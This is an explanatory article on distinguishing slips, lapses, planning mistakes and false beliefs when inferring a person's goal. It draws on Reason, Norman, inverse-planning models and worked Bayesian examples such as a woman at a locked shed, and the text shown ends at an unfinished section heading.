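# Telling slips, lapses and planning mistakes apart when inferring a person's goal

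## Kinds of human error and the task of inferring a goal

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to do from their actions. Psychologists study how people do this, and computer scientists write programs to do it. It is fairly easy when the person acts efficiently but harder when they make mistakes, because an action that fails to serve one goal can be a botched attempt at that goal or a sensible step toward a different one.

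Suppose a man sees his neighbour walk across her garden to the shed and assumes she wants the lawnmower. But the shed is locked and the key is in her kitchen. Several explanations are consistent with her wanting the lawnmower. She may have meant to go to the kitchen first but, while thinking about something else, followed the path she takes every morning. That would be a slip, an action that departs from what she intended to do at that moment. She may have meant to bring the key and forgotten, which would be a lapse, a failure of memory. Or she may have made a planning mistake, walking to the shed as planned because she never worked out that she had to go to the kitchen first, even though she knew about the lock and where the key was. She might also have planned soundly from a false belief, for instance that her son had left the shed open. Finally, she may not want the lawnmower, and if she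 is going to get the rake that leans against the outside wall, she has made no error.

The man at the fence sees the same walk in every case.

### Reason's three questions

The cognitive psychologist James Reason gave the division of errors into slips, lapses and mistakes its best-known form. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he sorts errors by asking three questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the person had a prior intention to act. If not, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. The second is whether the actions went as planned. If not, the person made a slip if execution failed, or a lapse if memory failed. The third is whether the actions achieved the desired outcome. If they went as planned but did not achieve it, the fault probably lies in the plan, and Reason calls the error a mistake.

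Reason acknowledges that schemes of this kind reveal little about the mental processes behind an error, so he adds a list of the stages that a successful action passes through. The person forms a plan, stores the intention until the right time and place, executes it, and checks now and then that things are going as they should. A missing step can come from any of these stages. The woman may never have put the key into her plan, may have lost the intention on the way to the door, may have dropped the step while carrying out the rest, and may then have failed to notice that her hand was empty. Because omissions can arise in so many ways, Reason expects them to be the most frequent type of error, and he reports that they are. This makes an observer's task harder, because the most common type of error gives little evidence of the stage at which it arose.

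Forgetting also comes in degrees. Someone who forgets almost the whole plan has an uneasy sense that there was something to do. Someone who forgets the intention halfway through may end up staring into an open refrigerator. In the mildest form, the person carries out the plan, believes it complete, and later finds that an item is missing, such as the forgotten key or the letter left on the hall table.

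Mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. In a rule-based mistake, the person meets what looks like a familiar problem and misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one, or fails to apply a good one. Reason's example of misapplying a good rule is a doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses meningitis. Knowledge-based mistakes happen in new situations, where the person has no ready rule and has to improvise. One of his medical examples is a junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for a lower dose and so does not reduce it for a patient who has the disease. Reason counts both this ignorance and poor reasoning from known facts as mistakes. Goal inference needs separate names for the two, because a person with a false belief may plan perfectly well. In the narrower sense used here, a planning mistake is a fault in the planning, not in the beliefs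 behind it.

### Two kinds of slip

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and built a theory of action to explain them. In his theory, schemas control skilled behaviour. Each schema is an organised unit of memory that controls part of an activity. The intention is the highest-level schema. It activates the schemas for the parts of the action, and each of these is triggered when the situation matches its conditions closely enough. The match need not be exact, which is one reason slips occur. Norman traces slips to errors in forming the intention, activating schemas or triggering them.

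Two of his subtypes matter most for an observer. In a capture error, a familiar habit takes over from a similar but less practised sequence. Norman's example is driving to the fish store by a route almost identical to his route home. If the extra schema he needs at one junction is not active enough, he drives home and arrives without fish. Reason calls such errors strong habit intrusions and puts them at about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips. He describes them as intact, well-organised sequences that recognisably belong to some other activity. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. He had followed a route that he normally drove in a single-decker, and he told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. An observer might have seen no error in his steering before the bridge.

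The second subtype is the description error, in which a person performs the right action on a wrong but similar object. Norman attributes this to the person specifying the intended act too loosely to single out the right object. People in his records put the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup with the same size opening, and threw a dirty T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in another room. An onlooker who saw only the lid go onto the cup could reasonably conclude that the person wanted to keep the coffee warm.

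Norman admits that many slips fit more than one of his categories. A man who picks up a ringing telephone and shouts "Come in" may have misjudged the situation or may have fallen into a habit. Norman also classes forgotten intentions as slips, caused by a loss of activation, whereas Reason would call them lapses. Reason's usage suits goal inference better because misdirected actions and missing ones provide different evidence. Norman observes that if a person forgets both the action and the intention, there is little to alert an onlooker. Johnson, in *Types of Errors*, teaching notes from the University of Glasgow, describes slips as easier to observe and suggests, with a question mark, that lapses are more covert.

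### Violations

Some wrong actions are violations rather than errors in any of these senses. HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. Reason came to the subject through the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In the chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he finds mistakes there by the people who planned the experiment, a serious slip by an operator who let the power fall below the required level, and then a series of deliberate departures from safe operating procedure. These departures did not fit his scheme for errors because the operators meant to break the rules, though they did not mean to destroy the reactor.

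Violations can reveal a lot about a person's goals. Reason points out that the Chernobyl operators' actions in the last half hour were all consistent with their aim of setting up repeated tests of an electrical device. Similarly, a muddy track across a park lawn shows where walkers want to go better than the paved path does. But a violation can also serve a goal unrelated to the task, as when a driver on the way to work speeds because speeding is fun. A rule-breaker may also misjudge the risk, so one act can be both a violation and a mistake. People who break a rule usually intend the breach but expect no harm from it, so an observer would usually be wrong to infer from the violation that they wanted the resulting harm.

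### An intention that the observer cannot see

Reason and Norman both classify an error by comparing what the person did with what the person meant to do. Norman's 1983 paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines slips as situations in which the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it. Applying that definition requires knowing the intention. To address this, Norman used slips that someone had written down immediately afterwards, with as full a record as possible of the person's thoughts. Even the person who acts is not always a reliable source. One of his informants poured orange juice into a coffee cup, drank it, and noticed the slip only when she later wanted coffee.

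An observer sees a person's actions but not the intentions behind them. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose has made a rule-based mistake. A pharmacist who reads the two prescriptions sees two wrong doses. To classify either error, the pharmacist must already have some idea of what the physician wanted, which is what goal inference is supposed to determine. An observer can avoid this circularity by considering goals and errors together and estimating how probable each combination is.

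### Bayes' rule and inverse planning

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the form of such a calculation. The observer starts with a prior, the probability of each goal before the person has done anything. For each goal the observer then needs the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with that goal would act as this person did. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the actions have come in:

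$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. Only the relative sizes of the results therefore matter. An odd action can be very improbable under the supposed goal and still leave that goal the most probable, provided that the action is just as improbable under all the others.

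The hard part of inferring a goal is working out the likelihood, which is how probable the observed behaviour is given each possible goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) introduce the problem in *Action understanding as inverse planning* with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically on the way to her goal, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand that nobody knew about. Their method, inverse planning, is based on the expectation that people choose efficient ways to reach their goals, given what they believe. For each possible goal, the observer works out how someone with that goal would plan and checks how well the plan matches the observed behaviour. A goal becomes more probable when its plan matches better than the plans for other goals.

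Baker and co-authors use a setting that keeps the planning simple. A figure moves on a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals and a wall. In each turn it can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, straight or diagonally. Each move has a cost proportional to its length, staying put costs as much as a straight step, and the costs stop when the figure reaches its goal. The best plan is therefore the shortest path to the goal.

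In their first experiment, 16 people watched such figures, which the instructions described as aliens, and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. In two of the displays the figure took the same path around the wall toward goal B, but in one of them the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut. Viewers of that display gave B a significantly lower probability while the figure was still going around. On the inverse-planning account, they reasoned that a figure heading for B would have gone through the gap. They would have made the same judgement if the figure had been heading for B but had overlooked the gap.

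Baker and colleagues compared several observer models, which are sets of assumptions about how goals and plans produce actions. The simplest gives the figure one fixed goal, so any detour counts as noise. Models that allowed the figure to change its goal, or to stop at a subgoal on the way, matched people's ratings significantly better. This is good evidence that people consider goals richer than a single destination, but weak evidence about how they treat errors, because the displays contained no forgotten steps or intruding habits for the viewers to recognise.

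### The Boltzmann model

All of these models need a rule that turns a plan into probabilities for actions, since a figure that always took the best step would make any detour impossible. The usual rule is the Boltzmann model, also called softmax, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ for someone with goal $g$. In the maze, it is the negative expected cost of reaching the goal starting with that action. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions. $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person becomes almost certain to pick the best action.

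The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects how an observer interprets a wrong step. Suppose a person stands in the middle of a long corridor with one goal at each end, can step only left or right, and incurs a cost of 1 per step. A step the wrong way wastes two steps, one out and one back. A person who wants the left-hand goal steps right with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 12 per cent, at $\beta = 1$, and about 0.25 per cent at $\beta = 3$. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, these are also the probabilities of the left-hand goal after the observer sees one step to the right. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would allow for more errors by raising the probability of a wrong step to 45 per cent, but then even a correct step is hardly evidence of the person's goal. Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a low $\beta$ fits most sequences of actions moderately well and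 none of them closely.

Under the formula, any departure from the best plan has to come from the random draw. The observer computes $Q_g$ from the true layout of the world, so the person in the model knows what every action is worth and has forgotten nothing. In the maze studies, the person also sees the whole environment, and each movement comes out as intended. Baker and colleagues list the assumption about movement among those that future research should test. Their framework could allow for some failures of execution, since they note that a golfer's model of the game includes uncertainty about where the ball will land. But it has no similar way to represent a forgotten intention.

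The Boltzmann model fits badly with the errors Reason and Norman describe. In the model, the probability of an error depends only on how much value it loses, so serious errors must be rare. Reason holds that an error's consequences depend largely on the circumstances and not on its psychological origins; the same sort of slip can lead someone to switch on a kettle instead of a toaster or move the wrong control in a nuclear plant. Errors that lose the same value must also be equally probable in the model, but in Norman's records someone put the sugar lid on a similar cup, not on the nearest flat surface. And because each step is a fresh draw, five steps the wrong way along the corridor have a probability of about 1 in 40,000 at $\beta = 1$, although a habit that took over once could lead a person the whole distance. The model implies that the woman at the shed knew the value of both fetching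 the key and leaving it, and happened to pick the worse option.

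## How each kind of error changes the probability of a goal

To allow for error, an observer has to estimate how often a person with a given goal goes wrong and what each kind of error would look like. Let $e$ stand for the kind of error, with "no error" as one of its values. The likelihood is then a weighted average:

$$P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) = \sum_e P(e \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, e)$$

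Here $P(e \mid \text{goal})$ is how common the error is among people with that goal, and $P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, e)$ is how probable the observed actions are if someone with that goal makes that error. Statisticians call this kind of average a mixture. The equation follows from the rules of probability alone, as long as the values of $e$ cover every case and do not overlap, so a slip combined with a lapse needs its own value. A rare error can account for most of the total if it makes the observed actions far more probable than the common errors do.

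Before the observer adds them up, the same terms give a joint posterior over goals and errors:

$$P(\text{goal}, e \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{goal})\, P(e \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, e)$$

Adding over the errors gives the probability of each goal, and adding over the goals gives the probability of each kind of error. Some observers need only one of these. A maths teacher already knows that the student is trying to solve the equation and wants to find the error. In *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths apply inverse planning to algebra to separate wrong rules, such as turning 3(2 + 5x) into 6 + 5x, from arithmetic slips, such as adding 5.9x and 3.2x as 8.1x. A robot helping in a kitchen needs the goal, and some current methods find it by dropping every term except "no error". *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal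 their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), for instance, lists among its limitations the assumption that people make no mistakes.

### The woman at the shed, in numbers

We return to the woman at the locked shed, leaving out the rake for now. The man at the fence thinks she is equally likely to want the lawnmower or to want to sit on the bench. She is standing on the lawn without the key, and each turn she steps in one of four directions. The shed is to the east, and the kitchen, where the key is, is to the west. The long bench runs along the north side of the lawn, so north is the right move to reach it from anywhere on the lawn. She makes the move she intends with probability 0.95. The remaining 0.05 is the slip rate, split evenly among the other three moves at about 0.017 each. All these figures are invented.

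She steps east. Suppose first that the man allows only for slips. If she wanted the lawnmower, she would go west for the key, and if she wanted the bench, she would go north. A step east is a slip in both cases, with the same probability, so the probability of the shed stays at 0.50. It is still 0.50 after three steps east, although by then she may be almost at the shed door.

Now suppose the man allows a 10 per cent chance that she neglects the key. Neglect here covers both forgetting the key and never having worked out that she had to fetch it first, since either would send her straight to the shed. The likelihoods of one step east become

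$$P(\text{east} \mid \text{shed}) = 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.017 \approx 0.110$$

$$P(\text{east} \mid \text{bench}) \approx 0.017$$

and the probability of the shed rises to 0.110 / (0.110 + 0.017), or 0.87. After three steps east the likelihoods are about 0.086 and 0.000005, which puts the shed above 0.999. The 10 per cent is a guess, but the guess soon stops mattering. With a 1 per cent chance of neglect the shed would stand at only 0.61 after one step, and it would still pass 0.999 after three.

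Suppose instead that she takes one step east, turns round and steps west towards the kitchen. A person who has neglected the key needs some chance of noticing, so let it be 0.1 after each step. (This would not visibly change the figure for three steps.) There are now three explanations to compare:

- She wants the lawnmower, had the key in mind, slipped and corrected herself: 0.9 × 0.017 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0143.
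- She wants the lawnmower and had neglected the key. She then either noticed or, less probably, slipped in the direction of the kitchen: 0.1 × 0.95 × (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.017) ≈ 0.0105.
- She wants the bench and slipped twice: 0.017 × 0.017 ≈ 0.0003.

| What she does | Probability of the shed, allowing slips only | Probability of the shed, allowing neglect too |
|---|---|---|
| One step east | 0.50 | 0.87 |
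| Three steps east | 0.50 | over 0.999 |
| One step east, one step west | 0.98 | 0.99 |

After she turns back, the man can be 99 per cent sure that she wants the lawnmower. He has little idea what went wrong, because if she does want it, the odds are about 58 to 42 in favour of a slip over neglect. So an observer can be confident of a person's goal without knowing which error they made. That is enough if the man only wants to offer to help her with the mower.

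The calculation depends heavily on the list of goals. If the rake is back, leaning against the outside of the shed, and is as likely beforehand as the other two goals, then three steps east are what someone who wants the rake would do. The rake's probability is then 0.91 and the lawnmower's is 0.09. If the person does want the rake, an observer who had not thought of it would be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the wrong goal.

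### A model that produces the errors

In the shed example the errors had fixed labels and rates. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, go a step further back and model an agent whose errors come out of the way it plans and acts. Their model has six lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
g_0 &\sim P(g_0) && \text{goal prior}\\
g_t &\sim P(g_t \mid g_{t-1}, g_0) && \text{goal transition}\\
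p_t &\sim P(p_t \mid s_t, p_{t-1}, g_{t-1}) && \text{plan update}\\
a_t &\sim P(a_t \mid s_t, p_t) && \text{action selection}\\
s_{t+1} &\sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) && \text{state transition}\\
o_t &\sim P(o_t \mid s_t) && \text{observation noise}
\end{aligned}$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the quantity on the left is a random draw from the distribution on the right. The agent starts with a goal $g_0$. At time $t$ its current goal is $g_t$, its plan is $p_t$, it is in state $s_t$ and it takes action $a_t$. The observer sees $o_t$, which may differ slightly from the true state. (The numbering of the states here is adjusted so that $s_t$ always comes just before $a_t$.)

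The second line accounts for goal confusion. At each step, with probability $\varepsilon_g$, an intact goal becomes garbled or a garbled goal returns to the original. In one of the two tasks, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and garbling shuffles the letters, so an agent that wants "pear" may build "paer" for a while. The best-fitting value of $\varepsilon_g$ in this task was 0.2, which means a confusion lasts five steps on average.

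Planning mistakes come from the third line. If the agent has a plan that covers its present situation, it keeps to the plan and does no more thinking. It plans again only when the plan runs out or when it finds itself in a state that the plan did not foresee. Then it draws a search budget $\eta$, the number of states it will examine before it stops:

$$\eta \sim \text{NegativeBinomial}(r, q)$$

After each state the agent continues with probability $q$, and it gives up at the $r$-th failure to continue. The other task is a maze in which the agent collects keys to reach a gem behind locked doors. The best-fitting values there were $r = 2$ and $q = 0.9$, which give an average budget of 18 states.

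The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm that always examines the most promising state next. The agent scores each state by $f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$, the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the cost that remains, and picks states at random with probabilities that favour low scores:

$$P_{\text{expand}}(s) \propto \exp(-f(s,g)/\gamma)$$

A higher $\gamma$ makes the search more erratic. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the plan that leads to the last state it examined, even if that plan doesn't reach the goal. In the maze, the rough guess is based on the distance to the gem and ignores locked doors, so an agent that plans only a short way ahead tends to head straight for the gem without the keys it will need.

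Slips come from the fourth line, where the agent carries out the planned action with probability $1 - \varepsilon_a$ and otherwise does one of the other possible actions at random. The full model fitted best with $\varepsilon_a$ at 0.05, the same slip rate as in the shed example.

To find the likelihood of a series of actions under a goal, the observer adds up over every series of plans that the agent could have had. If the goal stays fixed and the observer sees everything correctly, the sum is

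$$P(a_{1:t} \mid g) = \sum_{p_{1:t}} \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_\tau)\, P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)$$

This is the same mixture, with hidden plans in place of labelled errors. There are far too many plans to check them all, so Alanqary and colleagues use an approximate method from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), whose model they extended. The program keeps a few hundred hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a plan so far. After each new observation, it runs the model forward one step for each hypothesis and gives more weight to those that match the observation. From time to time it drops the hypotheses that match poorly, copies those that match well and tries out a goal it had discarded.

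### Adding a lapse

The 2021 model does not include memory lapses. Goal confusion comes closest, but the agent still acts on the garbled goal, and it keeps its whole plan until it has carried it out or has to replan. The two additions below are sketches that are not in the paper, and no data supports them.

When an agent drops a step, it loses one of the subgoals in its plan (fetch the key, walk to the shed, unlock it), losing subgoal $k$ with probability $\delta_k$. The agent then has to plan as if it had already completed that subgoal, until it notices the mistake. At each step it notices with some small probability, like the 0.1 in the shed example. Deleting the subgoal from the plan would not work, because the agent would soon reach a state that the plan did not cover, plan again, and restore the missing subgoal.

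A formula for $\delta_k$ can come from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HelpMeOut*, who simulate the errors that people with cognitive impairment make in household tasks. They give each subgoal an activation

$$u_k = \theta_{\text{goal}}(1-\theta_{\text{decay}})^k + \epsilon_k$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The simulated person omits the subgoal if $u_k$ falls below a threshold $\tau$. The probability of losing it is therefore

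$$\delta_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - \theta_{\text{goal}}(1-\theta_{\text{decay}})^k}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Wang and colleagues set $\theta_{\text{goal}}$ to 0.48 and $\theta_{\text{decay}}$ to 0.20 for impaired people, so the average activation falls by a fifth from each subgoal to the next. If memory works like this, an observer should make more allowance for a missing step late in a long task than for one near the start.

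A dropped goal is one the agent forgets altogether. A model can give the goal a small probability of disappearing at each step and, once it is gone, another probability of returning. While the goal is gone, the agent acts out of habit or in response to its surroundings. Those actions are equally probable whatever the original goal was, so they cancel out in Bayes' rule. If the observer knew when the goal had disappeared, the probabilities of the possible goals would stay as they were at that moment.

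Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, built a probabilistic method for recognising that an agent has given up one of its goals. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot that sees a pedestrian turn off towards an unexpected café infers that the pedestrian has switched to a new goal. Someone who has forgotten a goal may act just like someone who has given it up, until they remember it. An observer could include both possibilities in the mixture and give a forgotten goal a higher probability of being resumed than an abandoned one.

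### Random slips and habit slips

Random slips make every action weaker evidence of the person's goal, including the correct actions. With a slip rate of 0.05 and four possible moves, a step is 57 times as probable under a goal that calls for it as under a goal that calls for a different one. With a slip rate of 0.20, it is only 12 times as probable. An observer who cannot explain some other kind of error must count it as a slip, and therefore assume that slips are more common. When Alanqary and colleagues removed either goal confusion or limited planning from their model of the word task, the best-fitting slip rate rose from 0.05 to 0.20.

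This problem is worse for the Boltzmann model. In the maze, its best-fitting noise setting (the paper's $\alpha$, which corresponds to $\beta$) was 0.125, the lowest value tried and not far above the 0.1 at which even a correct step in the corridor gave almost no evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that this much noise also leads an observer to misinterpret backtracking. One of their agents picks up a key on its way to a blue gem, then goes back for a second key it also needs. After the agent turns round, the Boltzmann observer still gives a high probability to a yellow gem, because the model gives an agent that wants the yellow gem a fair chance of randomly undoing its own moves.

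Habit slips are not random. In an example from *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, someone turns on the computer to pay the bills and ends up answering email, just as a person who wanted to answer email would. A habit slip therefore counts as evidence for the goal the habit usually serves, and observers can correct for this only if they know the habit.

Norman's drive to the fish store shows how much allowing for habit can change the probability of a goal. Suppose a passenger is 90 per cent sure that the driver is going to the store, with a 10 per cent chance that he has changed his mind and wants to go home. The driver then takes the turning for home. If the passenger believes that habit takes over on one such drive in five, the store is still the more probable goal, at 64 per cent. That probability stays the same for the rest of the drive, because once habit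 has taken over, each further turn towards home is equally probable under either goal. *Effects of proactive control and reward incentives* explains that starting the first action in a well-learned sequence can set off the whole chain. A passenger who allowed only for independent slips, with a 5 per cent chance at each junction, would put the probability of the store at about 1 in 1,000 after three turns towards home.

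### Forgotten steps

An omission is hard to detect during a task. Wang and colleagues point out that people can do the parts of a household task in different orders, so a missing part may still come. They therefore count an omission as observable only when the person declares the task finished. Until then, the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose someone making coffee has a 10 per cent chance of forgetting the milk, and is otherwise equally likely to add it at any of four moments. The probability that they have forgotten it is 13 per cent after one of these moments passes without milk, 18 per cent after two, 31 per cent after three and 100 per cent after all four.

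If an observer initially thinks a person is equally likely to want black or white coffee, seeing a finished cup without milk raises the probability that they wanted black coffee to 0.91. This is because everyone who wants black coffee leaves the milk out, while only one in ten of those who want white coffee forget it. When someone forgets a step, the remaining steps look like a correct performance of a simpler task, so the simpler goal becomes more probable. Allowing for lapses keeps the probability of white coffee at 0.09 instead of zero, so the observer can still revise it upwards if the person then frowns at the cup.

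Sometimes a later action reveals the omission. Wang and colleagues immediately label a step as an error if it only makes sense after the missing one, such as storing an item before doing to it what the task requires. Walking up to a locked door without the key is such an action, which is why the man at the fence did not have to wait until the woman had finished.

### Planning mistakes

A planning mistake can be strong evidence for the goal it prevents the agent from reaching. In one of the mazes Alanqary and colleagues designed, the agent wants a red gem that lies behind two locked doors. It should first collect two more keys, but it uses the key it has on the first door and gets stuck at the second. Under the full model, the red gem becomes highly probable as soon as the first door opens, and people who watched the same animation agreed. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of the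 red gem falls at that moment, and the probability of the yellow gem rises because it is now the only gem the agent can reach without a key.

The two models differ in what they assume the agent knew. A Boltzmann agent that wanted the red gem would know how useful the key was and would hardly ever waste it. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead might well waste it, and if that agent wanted another gem, it would have little reason to open that door. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that earlier planning-based methods of goal recognition fail in such cases for a related reason: they assume that the goal is always achievable, so they cannot identify a goal that the agent has made impossible for itself to reach.

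Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that many kinds of faulty decision-making can make preferences easier to infer. In one of their examples, a driver behind other traffic may care a lot about speed or only a little. A driver who plans well acts the same way in both cases, so an observer learns nothing about the preference. A short-sighted driver tries to pass on the wrong side only if the preference for speed is strong, so the observer can tell which preference the driver has. Chan and colleagues also simulated agents with several biases in small random decision problems and inferred their preferences by exact Bayesian calculation. For every bias except one, there was some strength at which the biased agent's preferences were easier to infer than those of a perfectly rational agent.

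This works only if the observer models the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as rational ones with random noise, the results could be worse than keeping the prior. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noise, which suggests that recognising the kind of error matters more than knowing its exact rate. The agents were simulated, with biases that the researchers had chosen, so the study doesn't show how often a real observer would know which bias to assume.

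### Cues to the kind of error

How long a deviation lasts is one cue to whether the action or the plan was mistaken. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves the house without their keys. If the person turns back after one step, an onlooker would probably attribute it to a mistaken action, but if they get as far as the bus stop, a mistaken plan is more likely. This is because, in the mixture, each further independent slip multiplies the likelihood by 0.017, whereas someone following a faulty plan makes a single mistake in the planning, and each step after that has a probability of 0.95.

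Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make the same point about the Boltzmann model. They imagine a person who could walk to work by a short route but has taken a longer one for four days running. The Boltzmann model, which draws every choice afresh, still predicts the short route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the noise to a whole policy $\pi$, a rule that fixes how the person acts in every situation:

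$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the reward the person can expect from following the rule. Under this model, a person who has taken the longer route once will probably take it again.

The length of an error is a poor cue to its kind when a slip is long or a planning mistake is short. Habit slips can last as long as planning mistakes, as in the drive to the fish store. A planning mistake the agent corrects within a move or two looks like a slip, and Alanqary and colleagues suspect this is why the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on the planning mistakes in their word task.

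How soon people correct an error also helps to show which kind it was. In the 2021 model, a slip usually leaves the agent in a state that its plan did not cover, so it replans immediately. After a planning mistake, the agent's actions go as planned for a while, and it replans only when the plan runs out. A prompt correction therefore suggests a slip, and a late one suggests a planning mistake. The direction of the correction helps to identify the goal. The woman on the lawn turned towards the key, which makes it less likely that she wanted to sit down, because she would not need a key for that.

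When a person does not correct an action, the observer should think it less likely that the action was an error, but how much less depends on the kind of error. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people solving unfamiliar puzzle games, records recoveries after 916 of 1,002 failed attempts, so people recover from most failures, at least in that setting. Small errors may be an exception. *SPACER* (Upadhye, Li and Futrell, 2025) collects word substitutions from recorded conversations, along with other people's corrections of the transcripts. Speakers were more likely to correct themselves when the wrong word was far from the right one in sound and meaning, while readers were more likely to correct a word that sounded like a more plausible alternative. Speakers may leave small errors uncorrected because listeners can repair them. However, nobody knows what speakers meant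 when they did not correct themselves, so the analysis had to use the readers' corrections as a stand-in for the intended words.

The readers were relying on similarity, which is also a cue to description errors, such as putting the sugar bowl's lid on the coffee cup. Suppose an onlooker is 95 per cent sure that a person means to cover the sugar and 5 per cent sure that they mean to keep the coffee warm, and the person then puts the lid on the cup. If slips happen 5 per cent of the time and are equally likely to put the lid in any of ten wrong places, the probability that the person meant to cover the sugar falls to 9 per cent. If four slips in five go to the object that most resembles the right one, here the cup, it falls only to 44 per cent.

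People seem to make fine judgements of this sort about speech. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gibson and colleagues played listeners sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". When the speaker had a strong foreign accent, listeners more often took this to mean that the daughter received the candle, an interpretation that requires adding only the word "to". The accent had no such effect when the plausible sentence was two edits away from the one they heard. People also learn which errors to expect. Readers who had seen other sentences with swapped words were more likely to reverse "the oven cleaned the grandmother" than readers who had seen a mixture of errors.

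The 2021 model makes little use of similarity. Its goal confusion shuffles letters at random, so "paer" is as likely to come from "reap" as from "pear", although it has two letters in the right place for "pear" and none for "reap". Only the order of events can distinguish the two goals, because the agent builds from the bottom up. If it starts with the r and becomes confused later, it must have wanted "pear". Similarity doesn't affect the model's slips either. In some of the animations that Alanqary and colleagues made to illustrate slips, the agent picks up the block next to the one it intended, but in their model every other action available at that moment is just as likely.

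## Faulty plan, false belief or different goal: what behaviour can and cannot settle

An observer can often recognise a slip because it is brief or resembles the right action. These cues help much less when a person does what they meant to do and still fails. The plan or the beliefs behind it may be wrong, or the person may have wanted something else. The woman at the locked shed takes the same steps whether she never worked out that she needed the key or believed her son had left the door open.

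### Questions that rest on a false belief

*A Model of Plan Inference* (Pollack, 1986) addresses this problem for programs that answer questions. Earlier programs were designed on the assumption that the person asking had the same beliefs about actions as the program, so they could not represent a plan that makes sense only to someone with a false belief. Pollack treats a plan as a state of mind. A person has a plan if they believe they can carry out certain actions, believe these actions will bring about the goal, and intend to carry them out for that purpose. An observer judges the plan invalid if it depends on a belief that the observer thinks is false.

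In her main example, the user of a computer mail system wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file, and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty members can read it. Tom is not on the faculty, but he is the system manager, and permissions do not apply to the system manager. The user has got something wrong, and the most helpful answer depends on what it is:

| The user's false belief | A helpful answer |
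|---|---|
| Tom is not the system manager | He is the system manager |
| Permissions apply to the system manager too | Permissions do not apply to the system manager |
| The setting exists (on a system that lacks it) | There is no such setting, but a password-protected directory would keep Tom out |

The first two answers are to the same question in the same situation. The user's words don't show which belief is false, so the observer has to either rely on what the user probably knows about Tom or mention both facts.

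Pollack's program, SPIRIT, starts from its own rule that the setting keeps out anyone who is neither on the faculty nor the system manager. It can attribute the whole rule to the user, who must then be wrong about Tom, or a version with one condition missing. Pollack calls a question incoherent when no such belief would explain it, for example if the user knows that Tom is on the faculty. SPIRIT was a demonstration that handled a few examples, and it did not calculate how probable each explanation was.

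The scheme does not account for planning mistakes in the narrow sense. A user might know that Tom is the system manager and that permissions do not apply to system managers, yet fail to put the two facts together. An observer who looked for a false belief about a fact or rule behind the user's question would not find one.

The user at least states the goal. An observer who has only actions to go on must infer the goal and the belief together:

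$$P(\text{goal}, \text{belief} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{goal})\, P(\text{belief} \mid \text{world})\, P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{belief})$$

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models an agent whose beliefs change as it acts, then simplifies the model by assuming that the agent knows the true state of the world. Without that assumption, different combinations of goal and belief can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a person walks past a cupboard without opening it. If they are looking for a wine glass, they probably don't expect to find one there, but if they think there is a glass in the cupboard, they are probably looking for something else. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions for machines, includes similar situations, but each question supplies either the goal or the belief and asks about the other. An observer who knows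 neither can't tell which of the two explanations is right.

### One path, four explanations

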